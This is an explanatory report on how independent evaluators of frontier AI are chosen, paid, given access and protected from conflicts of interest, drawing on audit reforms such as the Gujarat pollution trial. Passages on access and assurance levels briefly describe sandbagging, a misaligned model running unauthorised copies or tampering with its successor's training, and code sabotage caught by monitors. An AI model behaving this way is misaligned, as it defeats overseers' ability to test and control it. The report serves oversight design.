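AEF-1 addresses a danger that a purely financial test misses, which is that an evaluator might own no shares and charge a fixed fee, yet let the developer choose the test and edit the findings. On conflicts of interest, though, it relies heavily on disclosure, which helps only if readers know how to act on it. The members also wrote the standard they follow, so a client should check one of their recent reports against all five headings before relying on their membership.

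### Could a rival be the evaluator?

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. If one of these companies audited a competitor for a fixed fee and neither owned shares in the other, the auditor would pass the Illinois test on a narrow reading. It would also have the expertise that most outsiders lack.

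A rival AI developer would fail the federal test for an IVO, because an AI developer cannot be independent of the AI industry. It should probably fail Anthropic's test too, because staff who own shares in the rival could gain from a damaging report, which looks like a major conflict. But the rival has no financial interest in the company under review, so a definition that covers only the link between auditor and client doesn't exclude auditors who profit from the client's failure. The Illinois attorney general could fill this gap by interpreting "financial interest" to include competition, but the phrase doesn't clearly cover it.

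### Caps, cooling-off periods and bans on shares

Other fields commonly treat income from one client as a threat to independence once it reaches 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has too few clients for evaluators to stay under these limits easily. If an evaluator worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord and each paid the same fee, every client would provide almost 17% of the evaluator's income. It would need seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and ten to get down to 10%.

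A firm can also meet a cap on the share of its fees from one developer by doing other work. To charge one developer $2 million under a 10% cap, it needs at least $20 million in total fees, which is easy for a large accounting firm and very hard for a small research group. A strict cap could therefore push work towards firms with less skill in testing frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. An evaluator with six clients that pay equal fees could meet a 20% cap. Any cap should count free computing and model access at their market price, or developers could avoid it by paying in kind.

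A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a developer and auditing it, or the reverse. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked for that firm on the company's audit within the previous year. Anthropic lists cooling-off periods as a possible extra safeguard but doesn't specify a length. A one-year gap would reduce an evaluator's temptation to please a future employer, but a former employee could still own shares in the developer. It would also keep experts from auditing a developer while their knowledge of its systems was most current.

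Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and would require others on the team to disclose theirs. Indirect holdings are harder to handle, because an ordinary index fund may own part of a frontier developer. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes in a public register, so that outsiders could notice a tie the client had overlooked or ignored.

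A lead auditor who signs a report can also certify that the evaluator had no conflicts of interest. Under the federal bill, the official who signs an IVO's report would do this. Evaluators who return to the same developer may grow too familiar with its staff, particularly if they work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating them. It also warns that a developer can undermine evaluators' independence if it has too much control over their notes and records.

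Strict rules could together exclude most of a small pool of experts, since many have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. Brundage and colleagues argue that an expert with a conflict of interest can do a narrow, disclosed job under an independent lead auditor. For example, a recent employee could explain how a company's monitoring works, while someone else decides whether it is adequate.

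An expert with a conflict of interest can work under an independent lead if the expert answers a specific question in writing and another person can check the answer. This arrangement fails if the lead is only a front for the expert, a danger Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Disclosing the conflict also does little good if the expert is the team's only biologist and nobody else can challenge the findings.

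### The dispute over effective altruism

Critics say that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement consider advanced AI a leading source of catastrophic risk. Curi reports that critics have singled out individuals at METR for ties to the movement and to companies they would be policing. Some White House officials and AI executives also think existing evaluation groups are too close to the top companies.

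Critics who question METR's independence cite its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and an Anthropic employee left to work at METR.

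METR answers that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

The charges need separate answers because the suspected biases would often pull in opposite directions. Someone who believes that AI may cause a catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while someone with friends or family at a developer might play it down. METR's published work gives limited support to either suspicion. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it agreed that the risk was very low but sharply criticised the company's evidence, including its survey. METR is unlikely to have agreed about the risk if it was determined to raise an alarm, and it had no need to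 criticise the survey if it was protecting Anthropic, though one review can't rule out bias.

METR's point about timing matters but is incomplete, because a board appointment usually follows weeks or months of discussion. The important date is when Christiano and OpenAI began talking about the seat. Unless that was after the investigation, when there would have been no such conflict to disclose, the investigator should have disclosed it or stepped aside, though that still wouldn't show that the findings were biased. A client should ask whether the former Anthropic employee holds shares in the company, and keep that person off reviews of Anthropic for a set period. Excluding people for the beliefs they share with a movement would be hard to do fairly and would remove many who chose this work because they take the risk seriously, so it is better to have a capable sceptic review the draft.

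### Is a government evaluator more independent?

Anthropic suggests that a government evaluator, which doesn't need a developer's fees, could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. Recent events at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, show the weakness of this idea.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

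Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 8 November 2026). The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's.

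Neither report shows that anyone changed a finding, and it is unclear whether White House involvement caused the centre to stop publishing. But CAISSI does badly on the test for political control. The administration can replace the centre's leaders and change whom they answer to without new legislation, and the public can no longer compare the centre's conclusions with its evidence. The president has also asked AI companies to police themselves and wants the United States to lead in AI, so political pressure could favour the companies even though they pay the centre nothing.

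No minister can dismiss METR's director, and METR can publish findings that embarrass the government, but it depends on donors and on companies' willingness to give it access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation generally as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Money and people also move between government and non-profit evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's funders. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the US centre, was listed as a speaker at the launch event announced in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* and has since worked at Transluce.

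A government evaluator is more independent of developers' money than a private one, but can be much less independent of politicians. It could be the more independent choice overall if it had a director on a fixed term, a protected budget and a legal duty to publish. CAISI, as the Associated Press describes it, is not the more independent choice. A private evaluator is safer when a finding might embarrass the administration, such as a finding about a model the government uses.

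### A checklist applied to Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives some details of Apollo's internal conflict-of-interest policy. The right-hand column lists the questions a client should still ask.

| Check | Published policy | Question for Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Generally asks for a fair market fee | What share of income comes from each developer? |
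| Payment for results | Refuses it | Did anyone discuss future contracts during the review? |
| Other money | Takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | What free computing or access does it receive? |
| Shares | Anyone with a financial interest in the organisation sits out that evaluation | Does this cover options, index funds and relatives' holdings? |
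| Jobs and family | No published rule | How long is the cooling-off period, and who has relatives at the developer? |
| Other business | No published rule on paid advice | What else has it sold to the developer? |
| Control of findings | Refuses work that would misrepresent its research | Who approves the final text? |
| Shared beliefs | Invites peer review and diverse views | Who outside its usual circle has read the draft? |
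| Political control | No published rule | Does any government provide much of its income? |

Apollo's rule on shares is stricter than the one Brundage and colleagues propose, because it applies to the whole team, not only the lead. Apollo's fees would satisfy the Illinois rule if Apollo and the developer had no other financial interest in each other. The income question should be settled first, because an evaluator that charges market rates to a handful of developers could easily get more than 15% of its income from one of them without breaking any rule in its published policy.

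## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, the evaluator still hopes for the next contract. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that large developers will commission their own annual audits under the Illinois act from 2028. A developer could therefore pay a strict auditor in full and hire someone else the following year.

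OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment or as credits for using its models, and that the compensation never depends on the results. But OpenAI also decides whom to invite to test its next model.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer for future work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project due to begin in early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff who will work on site and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce could therefore lose the larger project if its report on the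 pilot is harsh. It has some protection because it will publish which requests OpenAI declined and can take complaints to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms would make pressure easier to see, but OpenAI would still decide whether to invite an evaluator back.

Transluce is one of four evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, whose protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Those protocols address personal ties, which are a separate problem from an evaluator's wish to keep access. Brundage and colleagues point out that other fields partly offset that wish with compulsory audits, standard contract terms and regulatory oversight.

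### How evaluator shopping works

Evaluator shopping is when a developer chooses the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. It can happen without a bribe or a dishonest evaluator. Suppose four equally competent evaluators would all find that 8% of expert attacks get past a developer's safeguards. No law sets an acceptable rate, so each evaluator applies its own limit.

| Evaluator | Highest acceptable rate | Verdict at 8% |
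|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Inadequate |
| B | 5% | Inadequate |
| C | 10% | Adequate |
| D | 20% | Adequate |

If an outsider picked the evaluator at random, the developer would have a 50% chance of an adverse verdict. A developer that has read the evaluators' past reports can reduce that chance to zero by picking the evaluator itself. Its safest choice is D, which would approve the safeguards even if they were twice as leaky as expected.

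Now suppose two other developers, with rates of 3% and 15%, are also free to choose. All three hire D and pass, so the public cannot tell the best safeguards from the worst. With random assignment, their chances of passing would have been 75%, 50% and 25%, from best to worst. A, B and C earn nothing and have to relax their limits or leave the market, so next year's evaluators will be more lenient even though nobody has lied.

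A developer that controls which reports become public can also shop among equally strict evaluators. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If the developer privately commissions four reports, there is a 76% chance that at least one misses the flaw, and the developer can publish only the most favourable. A duty to disclose every evaluator it engaged would expose this, but would not stop a developer from hiring only D.

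### Enron, credit ratings and the reforms that followed

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the energy company Enron as a warning for AI. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

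The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can fine auditors, and restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. This made careless auditing riskier and limited the consulting income that had compromised Andersen, but companies still paid their auditors. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies rotate their auditors, but Congress did not require it. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing had turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 financial crisis, which came six years after the act became law.

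Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, are commonly paid by the borrowers they rate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake, which suggests that both the fee for a rating and the prospect of future work affect the result.

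In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. Borrowers could no longer wait for the rating before paying, but they could still go to another agency next time. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any field that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors, apart from the one they had tested themselves.

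### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, the plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since an auditor could lose its certificate for false reports and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

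Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Measuring everything properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

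- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

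The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system late in the second year to test its accuracy. Auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates (soot, dust and droplets), but the re-checks found that 59% were. Auditors often reported readings just under the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

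The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, but auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the reform, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). This difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

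The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Those plants were also the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The board later adopted much of the reform. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that new guidelines in 2015 required random assignment, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* says that auditors now get a predetermined fee.

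### Which parts of the reform worked

The trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from central payment, because every reformed plant got both, along with the re-checks. Together, the three changes worked even before the bonuses began, since auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year.

The researchers' reasoning suggests that each part would have been weak alone. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses which auditor to use, lenient auditors get more work. If the plant chooses the auditor and someone re-checks the readings, a reputation for leniency still has some value. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

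Separate evidence supports the bonuses. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses began, with no similar jump at the other plants. But the researchers introduced the bonuses at all the reformed plants at once, so some other change at the start of that year could have contributed. The evidence on re-checks is more tentative. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after someone had recently re-checked one of their plants. Extra income alone probably did not make auditors more honest, because firms working under both systems had that income whichever system an audit fell under.

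### What may not carry over to frontier AI

In Gujarat, an engineering college could measure the same chimney as the auditor and compare the two readings. A second AI evaluator can similarly repeat a capability test, but nobody can measure the true probability of a catastrophe and pay a bonus for the closest estimate. Accuracy bonuses could therefore work for test scores, but they would draw effort away from judgement, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, which would have earned no bonus.

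The market for frontier AI evaluation is also much smaller than the audit market in the trial. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms held the same certificate and could replace one another. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety have only a few hundred full-time staff in total, and many of these organisations specialise. If only two can assess biological risk, a developer can easily guess which one will be assigned and try to stay on good terms with both. Random assignment would still prevent the developer from dropping an evaluator that criticised it. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy, but say recent US history shows that this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

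AI evaluators also have more to learn about each client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. This would probably suit frontier developers, whose internal tools and monitoring take time to understand.

The effect on pollution depended on a board that punished the worst plants. If nobody can penalise a developer for a bad result, more honest evaluators would inform the public but might not change the developer's behaviour. The trial lasted only two years, and its researchers thought the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with auditors. In AI this could happen sooner, because the second evaluator would come from the same small community as the first.

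### The arrangements proposed for AI

Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a payment model because there is little evidence about the alternatives. Each of the main proposals replaces one incentive with another.

| Arrangement | Who proposes or uses it | Incentive it removes | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The Illinois act; OpenAI offers it | Pleasing donors or officials for money | Please the developer to win the next contract |
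| Pooled industry fund | Koivula and Tlaie; an option for Anthropic | Pleasing one developer for its fee | Please the fund's managers and the industry as a whole |
| Levy on developers | An option for Brundage and colleagues | Pleasing contributors who might stop paying | Developers lobby over the rate and who spends the money |
| Government funding | An option for Anthropic | Pleasing companies for money | Please the officials who set the budget |
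| Philanthropy | METR, among others | Pleasing companies for fees | Please donors and choose work that attracts them |
| Random assignment | Anthropic, for highly rated evaluators | Competing to be lenient | Impress the raters, then do the minimum once assigned |
| Compulsory rotation | Koivula and Tlaie | Pleasing a client to keep it indefinitely | Spend less effort on learning the developer's systems |

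Koivula and Tlaie give the most detailed proposal for the pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10–50 million per company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would select and pay the evaluators. Six companies would contribute $60–300 million in total. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million.

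Capital spending alone is a poor basis for the contribution, however, because a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending, so the formula would need to count rent as well. Companies paying into a voluntary fund could also all come to dislike the same strict evaluator and threaten to stop contributing. A levy set by law would remove that threat, so it is the better source of money if legislators are willing to impose one.

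Government grants would also free evaluators from industry money, but would expose them to the political risks already visible at the US testing centre. Philanthropy needs no new law and has supported much of the field, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small for the growing demand. A donor whose wealth is in AI company shares could also bring back the conflict of interest that donations were supposed to avoid.

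Insurers could also pay for evaluations. Brundage and colleagues like this idea because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that it can work without strong liability laws, since harm from AI could be global and affect many policyholders at once. An insurer also never pays more than the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to investigate the risk of a disaster that would cost a hundred times that limit.

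Pooled funding would still send all the work to D if the developer picked the evaluator. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested either pooled funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI itself refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Brundage's rule would be simpler to set up than a fund, and it directly addresses evaluator shopping.

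If an outsider assigns the evaluator, someone must also set the fee in advance. Otherwise the developer could underpay a strict evaluator, or the evaluator could charge whatever the developer would pay to avoid a bad report.

Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign the best evaluators to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Such ratings could reward persuasive writing over careful testing unless someone also rechecked some of the tests, as was done in Gujarat.

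Koivula and Tlaie would require evaluators to stop working with a developer after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. Such a limit achieves little on its own. Gujarat's old audit system had a three-year limit and still produced false reports, because each plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

Rotation also protects independence less in a small market. If three qualified evaluators serve three-year terms in turn, each can expect to return after six years away. Rotation can also lose useful knowledge. METR could judge Anthropic's February report partly from its own earlier tests of the model, and a new evaluator might have had no such results. An overlap of several months would let the outgoing evaluator pass on what it learned, though the new one might then inherit its blind spots.

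For a market this small, the best arrangement is probably a levy and random assignment for about three years. An independent body would choose the lead evaluator at random from those qualified to assess the risks in question, set the fee, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. The developer could object to a specific conflict of interest or security problem, but could not end the assignment because of a finding.

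Even without a law, a developer can adopt part of this. It can ask an outside body to draw an evaluator from a published list of qualified ones, commit to the fee and the full term before the draw, and disclose every evaluator it approached. The outside body should also compile the list, because a developer that writes its own can leave out evaluators it doesn't want.

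## Access, time and the right to publish

Even an independent evaluator can reach an uninformative conclusion if the developer shows it too little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who get limited use of a model, technical information they often can't verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies, where they can see much more, but both companies kept the right to remove evidence from what those evaluators publish.

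### What an evaluator must receive

The developer should hand over the unredacted risk report first, because an outsider can't dispute a passage it has removed. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a research speed-up of 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording. Readers with only the public version couldn't have checked that calculation.

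The evaluator also needs the most capable models the developer uses internally. The main reason, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise long before a release. A misaligned model could run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that recent incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught them. For the pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, all four companies gave METR access to their best internal models.

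A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge whether or not it has the knowledge. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, and for control over the filters that block harmful questions and answers. They also need the protected version to test how hard the safeguards are to bypass. OpenAI gave both versions to the organisations that tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks.

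It gave several other organisations the model's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Without them, an evaluator may conclude that a model lacks an ability when it is actually sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming because it has noticed the test. Traces are incomplete evidence, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

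Testing a model cannot show whether the developer's monitoring covers every place the model runs, or what staff did after the last alarm. The evaluator needs incident records for that. Without them, it has to take the company's word that nothing serious has happened. It also needs to question staff, who know things nobody wrote down. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

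Some experiments need more computing power and engineering than an evaluator has. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to a dangerous level. Few outsiders could have run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks, and changed the procedure in response. This was a sensible fallback, but the reviewers did not run an experiment of their own.

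Time limits how much an evaluator can do with its access. Under the EU Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluator should get a few days at the end to rerun its most important tests on the version that the developer will release.

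### Three levels of access

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each of the three.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
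| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative |

With black-box access (AL1), the evaluator can prompt the model and read its answers. This level can also include reasoning traces, helpful-only versions of the model and copies saved at different points in training, so it can exceed what an ordinary customer gets. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word and some of its internal activity, and can fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change all the internal activity and can retrain the model towards a goal the evaluator chooses. The developer can provide much of this access through a controlled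 interface, so the evaluator doesn't need its own copy of the model.

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The evaluator would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the model's output probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear, but not how likely the model is to express the same idea in other words.

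Access to information covers training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's internal tests and its safeguards. For internal tests, minimal disclosure could be a yes-or-no statement, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. With comprehensive disclosure, the evaluator reads the full reports and the transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards, and can see whether a low score came from a weak model or a poor test.

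Real arrangements don't always fit one level. In its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce gets essentially black-box access to the models, as in AL1, but it can also read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. That is far more than minimal information. An evaluator should state its model access, information and time separately, because a single label can hide a gap in one of them.

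### The four AI Assurance Levels

An evaluator can have excellent access to a model and still know little about the company. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose grade the whole audit by how much confidence it supports and how much the auditor has accepted without verification. The lengths in this table are approximate.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can establish | What it takes on trust |
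|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks | How a particular system behaves | Most of what the developer says about itself |
| AAL-2 | Months | Whether records and interviews support the developer's claims about the company | That the records are genuine and reasonably complete |
| AAL-3 | A year or more | Whether the claims hold across all the relevant systems, processes and risks | That nobody has organised a skilled deception |
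| AAL-4 | Continuous | That the developer has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Very little |

A developer might claim that its monitoring would catch a model that sabotaged the company's code. At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that the monitor caught 46 of 50 planted attempts. This audit could detect a weak monitor, but not whether the company switches the monitor off for its busiest research team.

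At AAL-2, the auditor might conclude from logs and interviews that the monitor ran on almost all internal work and that no incident went unreported. The auditor would probably notice the missing team, unless someone had left it out of the logs. An AAL-3 auditor could pull the logs directly from the company's systems and report that coverage stayed as high as claimed all year. That auditor would catch carelessness and ordinary concealment, but might not catch a group of insiders who had created false records.

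Only an AAL-4 auditor could conclude that the company had no way to hide a significant amount of unmonitored work. This is very hard to show because the company owns the computers and could run a model on machines the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor would have to account for nearly all the company's computing power.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and early pilots.

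Practice has since moved towards AAL-2. METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. This was the type of work done at AAL-2, but it covered only one question. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, which is little for an audit of a whole company. The evaluators still relied on data Anthropic supplied, so practice is still some way from AAL-3.

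### The dangers of letting outsiders in

An evaluator with deep access is a target for thieves and could misuse the access itself. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone without a copy
- tampering with the model
- ways past its safeguards
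- accidental exposure of information
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after the work is over

Any of these could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. The paper comes from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, and draws on 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of frontier developers. Google, which supported the project, has an interest in how much access such a framework would allow. The severity ratings are indicative, and the authors acknowledge they may have missed some risks.

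METR had security incidents in 2026 that fit two of the categories. In March, attackers stole a key METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious.

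Deeper access brings subtler risks. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with access to a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators that work for several developers may also unintentionally pass useful knowledge from one to another, even if they are honest.

The proposed protections are mostly ordinary security practice. Hurel and colleagues divide them into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles include giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning on the assumption that an attacker will get in. The model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators use it through a controlled interface. Evaluators' accounts can expire automatically, the developer can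 log what they open, and they can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

Some of these protections also help the developer watch the evaluator. If evaluators work on the developer's devices and the developer logs everything they do, it can see which weakness they suspect before they raise it. The contract should let the developer's security team read those logs to investigate a possible breach, but keep the logs from the people whose work is under review.

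### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever other companies did. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

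Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information but can't veto its reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less access and more limited rights to publish.

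The older terms gave evaluators much weaker protection. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, the company could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions. But even an unused veto can matter, because evaluators may soften a draft to avoid a veto.

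OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Evaluator and host | Size or length | Scope | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments | METR publishes; no veto | Certain sensitive information |
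| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone could tell | Two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; strength of its monitoring | METR publishes | Confidential information |
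| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
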